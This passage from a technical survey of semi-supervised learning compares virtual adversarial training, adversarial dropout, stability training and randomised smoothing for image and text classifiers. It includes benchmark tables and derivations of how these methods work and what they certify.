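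The two penalties make up for each other's weaknesses. A classifier that gives every image a 50% chance of being a cat has no smoothness penalty, but its entropy is as high as possible. Oliver and colleagues tried entropy minimisation alone on two crescent-shaped clusters of points, where a good boundary would run through the gap. The network scaled up its outputs until it was confident about every point, and the boundary cut through the clusters, bending around individual points. VAT penalises such a boundary because many points lie close to it.

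Entropy minimisation pushes the model towards the class it already considers most likely, even if that class is wrong. If the model gives a picture of a cat a 60% chance of being a dog, the penalty pushes that towards 100%. VAT does little to prevent this because its target is the same mistaken prediction. Its penalty also shrinks as the model becomes more confident, leaving mainly the labelled samples to change the prediction. In *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025) call this confirmation bias and say that it also affects pseudo-labelling.

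The term helped on balance in these benchmarks, where most predictions on unlabelled images were already right. Oliver and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.06 and measured gains of 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on SVHN, smaller than those in the 2017 experiments. The term can do harm in training against strong attacks.

### Why random perturbations fall short

Two things could explain why VAT beats random perturbations. Random directions vary between draws, so the gradient of the penalty is noisy and training may be less efficient. Or the objective itself may be worse, because to second order random noise penalises the average of H's eigenvalues instead of the largest one.

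Miyato and colleagues tested the first explanation on MNIST with all the labels. They measured the noise as the standard deviation of the penalty's gradient divided by the length of its average, and found that it was up to three times as large for random perturbations as for VAT. Averaging nine independent gradients cuts the standard deviation to a third, so they drew nine random perturbations for every image and averaged the resulting gradients. They tuned α to 7 for the random method, and kept α = 1 and a single perturbation for VAT. Both methods used ε = 2.

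Early in training, the averaged gradient was no noisier than VAT's. The random method still had a higher error, and its predictions changed more under VAT's perturbations. Gradient noise therefore cannot fully explain the difference, and Miyato and colleagues conclude that training has to target the direction in which the model is most sensitive.

The experiment gives weaker evidence about why the adversarial direction matters so much. It covers one dataset and fixes ε at 2 for both methods, although the main search for random perturbations on the same task allowed radii up to 50. A random perturbation must be much longer than a targeted one to change the prediction by the same amount, and a higher α compensates for this only while the second-order approximation holds.

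An earlier test by Miyato and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained networks on 16 labelled points from two curves, placed in a 100-dimensional space, and repeated this 50 times for each of two pairs of curves. VAT had a much lower average error than random perturbations on both pairs. In the examples they plotted, random perturbations gave a sensible boundary for two interlocking crescents but not for two circles.

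### The 2018 critique

By 2018, papers on semi-supervised learning were reporting large gains, but each used its own network, training schedule and baseline. Oliver and colleagues reimplemented the main methods on a single network. They tuned each method with 1,000 automated trials, and did the same for a baseline trained only on the labelled images.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 error, 4,000 labels | SVHN error, 1,000 labels |
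|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-labels | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π-Model | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| VAT | 13.86% | 5.63% |
| VAT and entropy minimisation | 13.13% | 5.35% |

The Π-Model penalises differences between predictions under random noise, augmentation and dropout (switching off random units). Mean Teacher is similar but takes its target from a running average of the network's past weights.

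The gains looked much smaller against a tuned baseline. The original Π-Model paper reported that the method cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 by 22 points, from 34.85% to 12.36%. In the shared test, it cut the error rate by 4 points. VAT did better than the other methods, removing about a third of the baseline's errors on CIFAR-10 and more than half on SVHN. The 2017 paper had no labels-only baseline for these two tasks, so these reductions measure VAT's benefit better than the error rates reported in that paper.

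Other ways of coping with few labels were just as good. Oliver and colleagues trained their network on ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs, and then on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. This gave an error of 12.09%, lower than VAT with entropy minimisation. After they removed the 252 ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10 classes, the error was 12.91%, still slightly lower. The same approach failed to give convincing results on SVHN, whose house numbers look little like ImageNet photographs. A larger, heavily regularised network reached 13.4% from the 4,000 labels alone, though the comparison is unfair to VAT, which was tested on a smaller network.

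Labels-only training has continued to improve. *SimMatchV2* (2023) lists a labels-only error of 16.10% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, 4 percentage points below the 2018 baseline.

Oliver and colleagues also objected to how researchers choose settings. The standard SVHN validation set has about 7,000 labelled images, seven times as many as the experiments use for training, and anyone who had those labels in practice would train on them. The 2017 MNIST experiment has the same problem, because it used 1,000 labels to choose ε for a classifier trained with only 100.

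Small validation sets give unreliable error estimates. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds whatever the true error rate, Oliver and colleagues calculated that an estimate accurate to within one point with 95% confidence needs nearly 20,000 images. That figure is pessimistic for an accurate classifier. At an error rate of 6%, the normal approximation gives about 2,200, still more than twice the size of the labelled training set for SVHN. When Oliver and colleagues cut the validation set to a tenth of the training set's size, they could no longer tell the semi-supervised methods apart. This matters for VAT because its radius, ε, has to be tuned for each dataset. It helps that VAT has only one important setting, but with 100 validation images, a user could more easily find a workable radius than the best one.

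Their last objection was that benchmarks take the unlabelled images from the same classes as the labelled ones. They trained a classifier for the six animal classes in CIFAR-10, with 400 labels per class, and took the unlabelled images from four classes, some of them vehicles. As the share of vehicles rose, all the methods, including VAT, performed worse, and using unlabelled data could give worse results than using none. They did not retune the settings for this test, and doing so might have reduced the harm.

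### What overtook VAT

The methods that overtook VAT on clean accuracy replaced its small calculated perturbation with strong augmentation, such as large colour changes, rotation and blanked-out patches. Unsupervised data augmentation (UDA) trains the network to give a heavily distorted image the same prediction as the original. FixMatch first classifies a slightly shifted or mirrored image. If the predicted probability is high enough, the predicted class becomes a pseudo-label for a heavily distorted copy of the same image.

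These distortions draw on human knowledge that VAT lacks, such as the fact that a cat remains a cat when the colours change. A colour change can also be far larger than any perturbation within VAT's radius.

*USB* (2022), a benchmark for semi-supervised classification, has nine image tasks with few labels. VAT ranks 12th, with a mean error of 34.55%, and FixMatch ranks 6th, with 30.39%. The gap varies widely. On satellite images with 20 labels, VAT's error is 24.77% and FixMatch's is 12.48%. On STL-10, a set of object photographs, VAT is slightly ahead with 40 labels but 10 points behind with 20.

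The leading methods have improved further since then. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) tests an addition to FixMatch and four newer methods, but does not test VAT. Its lowest error on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is 20.42% with 200 labels. VAT's error in the 2022 benchmark was 31.61% with the same number of labels. The setups probably differ slightly, but FixMatch has about the same error in both, so most of the gap is probably due to the methods.

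VAT can still come close to UDA and FixMatch when the unlabelled data are clean. *USE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels. It then kept all 50,000 CIFAR-100 images in the unlabelled pool and added images from other datasets until they made up 80% of it. Clean accuracy was as follows.

| Training method | CIFAR-100 images only | 80% Tiny ImageNet | 80% SVHN |
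|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 67.5% | 64.0% | 69.6% |
| VAT | 69.8% | 55.8% | 70.6% |
| FlexMatch | 70.8% | 67.0% | 68.1% |
| UDA | 71.3% | 66.1% | 70.8% |

Training on the 200 labels alone gave 64.7% accuracy. With clean unlabelled data, VAT was ahead of FixMatch and 1.5 points behind UDA, though differences this small could change with another choice of labelled images. With Tiny ImageNet images (photographs of everyday objects from 200 classes) in the unlabelled data, VAT was 9 points less accurate than training on the labels alone. Images of house numbers from SVHN did not reduce its accuracy.

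Chen and colleagues point out that UDA, FixMatch and FlexMatch ignore unlabelled images on which the model is unsure, whereas VAT uses every image. This fits the Tiny ImageNet result, because photographs that resemble several CIFAR-100 classes are likely to lie near the decision boundary, where VAT's penalty is strongest, and so can shift it to the wrong place. House numbers probably lie too far from the CIFAR-100 images to do this. When Chen and colleagues removed the most uncertain images before training, VAT's accuracy with 80% Tiny ImageNet rose to 70.4%.

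Strong augmentation, however, requires knowing which distortions preserve the class. Jia, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task*, warn that methods relying on it perform best on public datasets but can fail badly in real use. Rotation, for example, is unsuitable for handwritten digits because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. VAT doesn't require this knowledge, only inputs that can change by small amounts.

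This makes virtual adversarial training (VAT) useful for data other than photographs. Recent papers mostly use it as a baseline or a component. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026) includes it as a baseline on both tabular data and images. *CPDA* (2026) adapts a time-series classifier to data from a new source, and adds VAT's penalty to limit the effect of wrong pseudo-labels. *Advancing Real-World Parking Slot Detection with Large-Scale Dataset and Semi-Supervised Baseline* (2025) perturbs a network's internal features with VAT instead of random noise. *SuperCM* (2025) adds a clustering term to VAT, which raises accuracy on MNIST with 100 labels from 97.14% to 98.84%.

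### Perturbing text

Text poses a problem for VAT because a word cannot change by a small amount. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) instead perturbed the word embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words. They joined all the embeddings in a document into one long vector, then did the same calculation as for images.

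A network that learns its own word embeddings could make them so large that a perturbation of length ε hardly matters, which would reduce the penalty without making the classifier more stable. To prevent this, the embeddings are rescaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its frequency.

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) was tested on telling positive IMDB film reviews from negative ones, using 25,000 labelled reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones. The network had already learned to predict the next word in these reviews. Its test error was 7.39% without perturbations, 6.78% with random perturbations of the labelled and unlabelled reviews, and 5.91% with VAT.

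VAT also changed the word embeddings. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so a network trained to predict words gives them similar embeddings. "Bad" was the third-closest word to "good" in the baseline and the 21st-closest after VAT. If their embeddings had stayed close, a small perturbation could have reversed the meaning of a review.

VAT raised the error on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short extracts from film reviews, from 17.9% to 19.1%. Training used fewer than 10,000 labelled extracts, averaging 20 words, and almost 8 million unlabelled Amazon reviews. Miyato and colleagues, who had tuned ε but not α, suspect that the penalty outweighed the labelled loss. Adding supervised adversarial training to VAT lowered the error to 16.6%.

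The text version is not meant as a defence against attacks, because an attacker can change only the words and a perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no actual word. Later work on semi-supervised text classification still perturbed embeddings, for instance *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020). However, general comparisons can omit the text version. Chen and colleagues left VAT out of their 2026 tests on Yelp reviews because the standard version does not run on text.

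## Perturbing the network instead of the input: adversarial dropout

Where VAT changes the input, adversarial dropout keeps the input fixed and switches a few hidden units on or off, choosing the ones that most change the prediction. Training then penalises that change, which again needs no label. On ordinary images the method is roughly as accurate as VAT, and in several experiments combining the two worked better than using either alone.

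### Two random masks that should agree

Ordinary dropout switches off hidden units at random during training, often half of a layer. If h lists the layer's outputs and ε is a mask of ones and zeros, the next layer receives hᵢεᵢ from each unit i. Every training step uses a new random mask, so the network cannot depend too heavily on any one unit. At test time all units stay on.

During training, the same image therefore gets a slightly different prediction each time it goes through the network. The Π-Model, which did moderately well in the 2018 comparison, uses this difference as a training signal. In *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Laine and Aila (2016) ran every image through the network twice, with separate draws of dropout, noise and augmentation, and penalised the squared difference between the two sets of class probabilities. They raised the weight of the penalty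 slowly from zero over the first 80 epochs, because if it rose too fast, the network easily got stuck in a solution that did not classify the images meaningfully.

Both masks in the Π-Model are random, so the method has the same weakness as random noise on the input. Most draws give little information about the units the prediction is most sensitive to.

### Choosing the second mask

Park, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning*, kept one random mask, εˢ, and replaced the other with the worst mask they could find nearby:

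εᵃᵈᵛ = the ε that maximises D( t, pθ(· | x, ε) ), with at most F entries different from εˢ

Here pθ(· | x, ε) is the prediction with mask ε, and F is the maximum number of flips. In supervised adversarial dropout, the target t is the true label. In virtual adversarial dropout, t is the prediction under the random mask, pθ(· | x, εˢ), so the method works on unlabelled images. The penalty is the divergence between t and the prediction under εᵃᵈᵛ.

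This is an online target, like VAT's. But VAT's definition treats the target as a constant, while both predictions in the formula for virtual adversarial dropout are written with adjustable weights.

Without the budget, the search could switch off the whole layer, so nothing would reach the layers above and no gradient could pass back through it. Keeping the masks close also ensures the two versions of the network share most of their weights.

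Park and colleagues write the limit as a Euclidean distance between two dropout masks, but their settings show that they count flips. On MNIST they allow 10 flips in a layer of 2,048 units, whereas a Euclidean distance of 10 would allow 100.

### Scoring each unit

A layer of 128 units has about 5.4 billion masks that differ from a given mask in exactly six entries, so trying them all is impractical. Park and colleagues instead let the entries take any value between 0 and 1 and approximate the divergence with a first-order Taylor expansion.

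At the random mask itself, the two predictions are the same, so the gradient is zero. This is the problem that led VAT to second derivatives. Park and colleagues get round it by taking the gradient at the full network, where every mask entry is 1 and the prediction usually differs from the target:

D(ε) ≈ D(1) + Σᵢ (εᵢ − 1) sᵢ, where sᵢ = hᵢ · ∂D/∂hᵢ

The score sᵢ comes from the chain rule. The next layer receives hᵢεᵢ, so lowering εᵢ slightly below 1 has the same effect as shrinking hᵢ by the same proportion. A unit whose output is zero has a score of zero, because switching it off changes nothing.

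Like VAT's, this solution approximates one power iteration. If the divergence were exactly quadratic in the mask, the gradient at the full network would be the Hessian multiplied by the difference between the full mask and εˢ, which is one power iteration starting from the units that dropout switched off. The approximation is much rougher than VAT's, because VAT computes its Hessian-vector product with a step of 10⁻⁶, whereas here about half the mask entries change from 0 to 1.

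### Flipping the units in order

The score is positive if the divergence is larger with the unit on, and negative if it is larger with the unit off. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Draw a random mask and compute the target.
2. Run the network with all the layer's units on, and backpropagate the divergence to the layer to get the scores.
3. Sort the units by the absolute value of their scores, largest first.
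4. Go down the list. Switch on any unit that is off and has a positive score, switch off any unit that is on and has a negative score, and leave the rest alone.
5. Stop when the budget runs out or the list ends.
6. Run the network with the new mask and compute the penalty.

Take five units with the random mask (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) and a budget of two flips.

| Unit | Score | State in the random mask | Action | Estimated gain |
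|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | On | Leave on | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | On | Switch off | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | Off | Switch on | 0.3 |
| 4 | −0.1 | On | None, budget spent | 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | Off | None, budget spent | 0 |

The result is the mask (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), with an estimated gain in divergence of 0.8. Unit 1 has the highest score, but it is already on. Park and colleagues treat the choice as a knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most value into a limited space. Since every flip uses the same amount of the budget, sorting is enough to find the best answer under the linear approximation.

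The version of the paper that Park and colleagues published in 2018 sorts the scores from largest to smallest absolute value, as above. An earlier preprint sorts them from smallest to largest, which in this example would flip units 5 and 4 for a gain of only 0.15. The published loop also has a small mistake. It checks that the mask is within the budget before each flip rather than after it, so following it literally gives one flip too many. In this example, that would switch off unit 4 as well.

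The gain of 0.8 is useful for ranking masks but does not reliably estimate the divergence. At the random mask, where the true divergence is zero, the same linear formula gives D(1) − 0.35, which is zero only by coincidence.

Ouali and colleagues point out that adversarial dropout and VAT both need extra forward and backward passes. The extra backward pass is shorter in adversarial dropout because it stops at the masked layer, while VAT's has to reach the input. Ouali and colleagues describe a slightly different method, in which the full network supplies the target and the gradient is taken at the random mask. This gradient is generally not zero because the two masks differ.

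### Error rates on digits and photographs

On MNIST with 1,000 labels, virtual adversarial dropout had a test error of 0.99% and the Π-Model 1.00%. The gap is one image in the 10,000-image test set, and the standard deviations over eight runs were at least 0.07 points. The preprint says the difference is not statistically significant, but the published version counts it as an improvement. Both methods did better than VAT (1.35%) and ordinary dropout (2.99%).

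The results on colour images are more informative. Park and colleagues ran all the methods below on the same network, five times each, and tried both the KL divergence and squared error as the penalty.

| Training method | SVHN error, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10 error, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Π-Model | 4.35% | 12.62% |
| VAT | 3.74% | 11.96% |
| Virtual adversarial dropout (KL) | 4.16% | 11.68% |
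| Virtual adversarial dropout (squared error) | 4.26% | 11.32% |
| Virtual adversarial dropout (KL) and VAT | 3.55% | 10.07% |
| Virtual adversarial dropout (squared error) and VAT | 3.55% | 9.22% |

Choosing the mask adversarially works better than drawing it at random on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the squared-error version improves on the Π-Model by 1.3 points. VAT is better than adversarial dropout on SVHN but slightly worse on CIFAR-10, where its originally reported error of 11.36% is practically the same. Park and colleagues list a lower CIFAR-10 error for VAT, but that result included entropy minimisation.

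The experiments on colour images used a special case of the algorithm. The starting mask kept all 128 units on, so the algorithm could only switch units off, up to six of them. The network with the starting mask was therefore the same as the full network, and the gradient would have been zero without the input noise and the ordinary dropout in a lower layer, which make two passes with the same mask give different predictions. The preprint by Park and colleagues mentions this exception. The noise serves the same purpose as VAT's random starting direction.

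### Does sparsity explain the gain?

Park and colleagues suggest that adversarial dropout helps by making the network's activity sparser, meaning fewer units respond strongly to any one image. They tested this on autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) with one hidden layer of 256 units. On 1,000 MNIST test images, the autoencoder trained with adversarial dropout had fewer highly active units and a lower average activity than those trained with ordinary dropout or no dropout. It also had fewer "dead" units, which are inactive for many different inputs.

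This is weak evidence for the explanation. The autoencoders had no classes to predict, and Park and colleagues did not report the same measurements for their classifiers. The autoencoders trained with ordinary dropout and those trained with adversarial dropout also had similar errors on test images, so the extra sparsity brought no clear benefit in the one experiment that measured it. A better test would be to make a classifier equally sparse by some other means and check whether its accuracy rose as much.

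Their analysis of linear regression is more precise, though it covers only the supervised method with masks on the input features. Suppose the target is 4 and two features contribute 2 and 1 to the prediction, so the squared error is 1. Removing the first feature raises the error to 9, and removing the second raises it to 4. If the mask can remove only one feature, adversarial dropout penalises the model only for its dependence on the first. In general, the penalty falls on the few features whose removal would increase the error most, and it grows with the size of those features. Supervised adversarial training on the input penalises the model's sensitivity to every feature, whatever its size.

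### Switching off whole feature maps

Adversarial dropout, as Park and colleagues designed it, suits fully connected layers. A convolutional layer produces feature maps, which are grids that record where in the image a pattern occurs. Switching off a single entry in a map has little effect because neighbouring entries tend to carry much the same information.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Drop to Adapt*, solved this by switching whole maps on or off. Their *Supplementary Material for Drop to Adapt* derives a map's score as the sum of its entries' scores and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Positive and negative scores within a map can cancel out, so a map may get a low total even if parts of it matter a lot.

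Adversarial dropout has also been extended to networks for text and speech. *Adversarial Dropout for Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a method that disconnects the units that contribute most to correct predictions over the course of a sequence.

### Labels from one source, images from another

Lee and colleagues designed their method for domain adaptation, where the labelled and unlabelled images come from different sources. In the VisDA-2017 benchmark, the labelled set has 152,397 computer-generated pictures of objects in 12 classes, and the aim is to classify an unlabelled set of 55,388 real photographs of the same classes. A decision boundary that suits the generated pictures may run through a cluster of photographs, and a smoothness penalty on the photographs can move it out of the cluster.

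*Adversarial Dropout Regularization* (Saito, Ushiku and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier method that draws both masks at random and makes the training of the weights adversarial instead. It splits the network into a lower part, which extracts features, and an upper part, which classifies them. One step trains the upper part to make its two masked predictions disagree on the unlabelled images, while still classifying the labelled ones correctly. The next step trains the lower part to make the two predictions agree, which it can do only by producing features far from the decision boundary.

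This leaves the upper part of the network sensitive to dropout by design, so Saito and colleagues trained a second classifier on the final features, which raised accuracy on VisDA from 73.9% to 74.8%. Lee and colleagues didn't need a second classifier, because their method searches for harmful dropout masks and trains all the weights to resist them.

With the same type of network, Lee and colleagues reached 81.5%, compared with 50.8% for training on the generated pictures alone, but their full method also includes VAT and entropy minimisation. Without VAT, it reached 77.4%, only 2.6 points above Saito and colleagues' result.

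When Lee and colleagues used a smaller network, their full method reached 76.2% on average but recognised only 3.3% of the knives, slightly fewer than with no adaptation. Their method was also weaker than its competitors when the labelled set had just 50 images per class. They explain that the penalty relies on the classifier already being accurate on the labelled source.

### Whether the two methods complement each other

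Park and colleagues call VAT and virtual adversarial dropout complementary because the combination did better than either alone. On CIFAR-10, adding VAT to virtual adversarial dropout cut the error by 2.1 points, many times the standard deviation. But the combination has two smoothness penalties, while each method alone has one. They did not compare it with VAT plus a different second penalty, such as the Π-Model's, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain depends on combining these two methods in particular.

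The VisDA experiments come closer to answering this, because Lee and colleagues applied adversarial dropout to units in the classifier and to feature maps in the layers below. All the versions they tested also used entropy minimisation.

| Penalties | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network |
|---|---|---|
| VAT | 67.1% | 73.2% |
| Dropout on units | 74.7% | 77.0% |
| Dropout on units and on feature maps | 75.0% | 77.4% |
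| Dropout on units and VAT | 75.4% | 81.2% |
| All of them | 76.2% | 81.5% |

In the larger network, adding a second dropout penalty raised accuracy by 0.4 points, and adding VAT raised it by 4.2 points. This is good evidence that VAT contributes something that more dropout does not. In the smaller network, the gains were 0.3 and 0.7 points, which are too close to support the same conclusion without repeated runs.

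VAT can complement adversarial dropout, but not on every task. Lee and colleagues switched VAT off for labelling each pixel of street scenes, because it interfered with learning the task. They also set its weight to zero in two of their five experiments on small images, after a search that used a few labels from the target images.

### Stable under masks, untested under attack

Park, Saito, Lee and their colleagues all measured accuracy on ordinary test images. None of the three papers reports an attack on a trained classifier's inputs, so none gives figures for robust accuracy.

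A classifier that performs well under dropout masks may still perform poorly under attack. A mask removes or restores a few units in a layer and leaves the outputs of the others unchanged, whereas a change to the input can shift every unit in the layer, by amounts that depend on the layers below.

In a hypothetical network with two classes, 100 hidden units each have an output of 5. The network averages the outputs, subtracts 3, and converts the result, 2, into a probability of 0.88 for class 1. Switching off any six units lowers the average to 4.7 and the probability to 0.85. The divergence is only 0.005, so adversarial dropout adds almost no penalty. Yet a change of 0.1 to the input could lower every unit's output from 5 to 1, which would reduce the probability of class 1 to 0.12 and change the prediction to class 2.

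A network can become stable under masks just by spreading the evidence over many units, even if they all respond sharply to the same small change in the input. Conversely, if a network relies on a single unit that responds only slightly to small changes in the input, those changes won't change its prediction, but a mask that switches the unit off will.

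## Random noise instead of an attack: stability training and certified robustness

Adversarial methods use extra passes through the network to search for the most harmful perturbation. Stability training instead adds random noise to the input. Small random noise barely changes a prediction, so the noise has to be large. Large noise also makes a guarantee possible. If a network usually gives the same answer for noisy copies of an image, the result of a vote over those copies provably stays the same under every attack within a certain radius.

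### Stability training in 2016

In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016), Zheng, Song and colleagues wanted networks to withstand the ordinary processing that images go through online, such as JPEG compression, thumbnail resizing and cropping. They found that such small changes could alter a prediction even when nobody intended an attack. In one example, two neighbouring video frames looked identical, but a network gave one a 27% chance of showing a fox and the other a 63% chance.

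Their loss for one image is

L(θ) = L₀(θ, x) + α · D( pθ(· | x), pθ(· | x + z) )

L₀ is the ordinary loss on the clean image and its label, and α is the weight of the stability term. The noise z has an independent Gaussian entry for each pixel value, with standard deviation σ on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. Zheng and colleagues describe D as the KL divergence, but their formula is the cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction. So if the gradient passes through the clean prediction, the term also pushes the network towards confident answers, as entropy minimisation does.

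Stability training uses Gaussian noise rather than the distortions themselves because a network that resists one type of distortion may not resist another, and noise roughly approximates many types.

Training with noise usually means data augmentation, which trains the network to classify each noisy copy with the label of its original. Stability training applies the label loss only to the original. Zheng and colleagues chose this after augmentation made their network worse at ranking images by similarity. Its score, the number of comparisons ranked correctly minus the number ranked wrongly, fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 at σ = 0.1 and 5,065 at σ = 0.2. They did not report a version with a small weight on the labelled noisy copies, so part of the difference between the two methods could come from stability training giving the noise less weight.

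On ImageNet, stability training helped most when the compression was severe:

| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, stability training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61.1% | 67.9% |

Adding a noisy copy of each input doubles the batch in the forward pass. To save time, Zheng and colleagues first trained the network normally, then added the stability term while training only the final fully connected layers. In their experiments, this worked as well as training the whole network with the term from the start.

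On the ranking task, stability training helped much more with compressed images than with thumbnails. Compression lowered the ordinary network's score by 26 points and thumbnails by 152. Stability training raised the score by 74 points on compressed images but by only 12 on thumbnails. Compression leaves scattered errors that look rather like noise, whereas resizing leaves errors along the edges of objects, which Gaussian noise probably imitates less well.

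### Stability training against data augmentation

Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared stability training with augmentation more widely, using several distortions and strengths. They trained a network on undistorted images from 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for up to 30 epochs, then continued for up to 10 more with one of the two methods.

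Augmentation tended to work best near the distortion strength used in training. With Gaussian noise, the best augmented network beat stability training at the noise level chosen for the comparison but did worse at other levels. After training on thumbnails, even the best augmented network was nearly 10% less accurate on JPEG images than a network with no such training, while stability training caused no loss. Laermann and colleagues also found that the results of stability training varied much less with the settings, which is useful when the distortions aren't known in advance.

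Gaussian noise was the best training distortion for stability training, even when the test images were compressed or resized. However, training on noise gave no noticeable protection against rotation or cropping. With rotations, neither of the two versions of an image is clearly the original, so Laermann and colleagues averaged the KL divergence in both orders, which worked better than using one order.

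Stability training with Gaussian noise also raised accuracy under a single-step adversarial attack. This is weak evidence of robustness, as Laermann and colleagues acknowledge, since stronger attacks often succeed where single-step attacks fail. Adversarial training with labels did better against attacks of medium strength.

### What random noise penalises

The second-order approximation from VAT shows how noise differs from a targeted perturbation. The component of z along each eigenvector of the Hessian H has mean zero and variance σ², so

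average of ½ zᵀHz = ½σ² (μ₁ + μ₂ + …)

Noise penalises the sum of the eigenvalues, whereas VAT penalises only the largest, with ½ε²μ₁.

If H has only one nonzero eigenvalue, as it does with two classes, the two penalties are equal on average when σ = ε. In the earlier logistic example, the eigenvalue was 4, so noise with σ = 0.1 gives an average penalty of 0.020, the same as VAT's estimate at ε = 0.1. That model had two inputs. Suppose we add another 3,070 inputs that the model ignores, to match the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The penalty stays at 0.020, but the typical length of the noise is now

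σ√3,072 ≈ 55σ = 5.5

so the noise is 55 times as long as the VAT perturbation that has the same effect, even though the change to any one pixel value is moderate.

The match holds only on average. The penalty from a single draw depends on the square of the noise component along u₁, and about 68% of draws give a below-average penalty. Drawing new noise each time an image is used in training compensates for this.

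When several eigenvalues are nonzero, the two penalties also favour different networks. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 2, reducing either by 1 lowers the noise penalty by the same amount, but only reducing the 4 lowers the VAT penalty.

At large σ, the approximation fails because the penalty depends on how the network behaves on visibly noisy images far from x, which the derivatives at x do not determine. Randomised smoothing uses the network's behaviour on these noisy images.

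### How randomised smoothing gives a guarantee

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a new classifier g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise to it many times, runs f on every copy, and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + z) = c )

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move x without changing g's answer. Let p be the probability that f gives the top class on a noisy copy, with p above one half. Then g gives the same answer for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

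R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A more general version also uses the probability of the second most likely class, which can give a larger radius.

The proof looks for the base classifier that an attack would hurt most. Moving x by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all the classifiers that give the top class with probability p around x, the one that loses most from this move has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. After the move, its probability for the top class is

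Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

This probability stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee does not depend on how f works or how it was trained. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed if p is all we know about f.

Take σ = 0.25 and p = 0.96. Since Φ⁻¹(0.96) is 1.75, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.75 ≈ 0.44. A perturbation that moves each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 2/255 has an ℓ2 norm of at most

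(2/255) × √3,072 ≈ 0.435

The guarantee therefore also covers every ℓ∞ attack of radius 2/255. The noise has a typical length of 13.9, about 32 times the certified ℓ2 radius.

Certifying the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 this way is much harder. It requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, almost seven times σ, so f would have to give the same answer on all but about two in a trillion noisy copies. A larger σ makes this requirement less extreme but makes the images harder to classify.

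### What the guarantee costs

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class, then another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, they put it into the formula for R. Otherwise the procedure abstains. The guarantee is therefore statistical, with at most a 0.1% chance per image of certifying too large a radius.

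Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the lower bound on p is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above about 0.95.

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on a graphics processor, and one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. Predicting with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain by moving an image to a point where two classes receive almost equal votes.

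A larger σ makes it possible to certify larger radii but lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, using a classifier with 44% clean accuracy.

### Training the base classifier

The theorem covers any base classifier f, but the radius is useful only if f recognises noisy images, and a network trained only on clean images generally does not. Cohen and colleagues used ordinary augmentation, giving noisy copies the labels of their originals. Carmon and colleagues instead used stability training, which penalises the KL divergence between the predictions on clean and noisy images, with a weight of 6.

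To isolate the effect of the loss, Carmon and colleagues trained the same 110-layer network on labelled CIFAR-10 images, once with stability training and once with augmentation. Compared with augmentation, stability training raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 by about 13 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 3. On a larger network, augmentation was better at radii below 0.25 and stability training was better above that.

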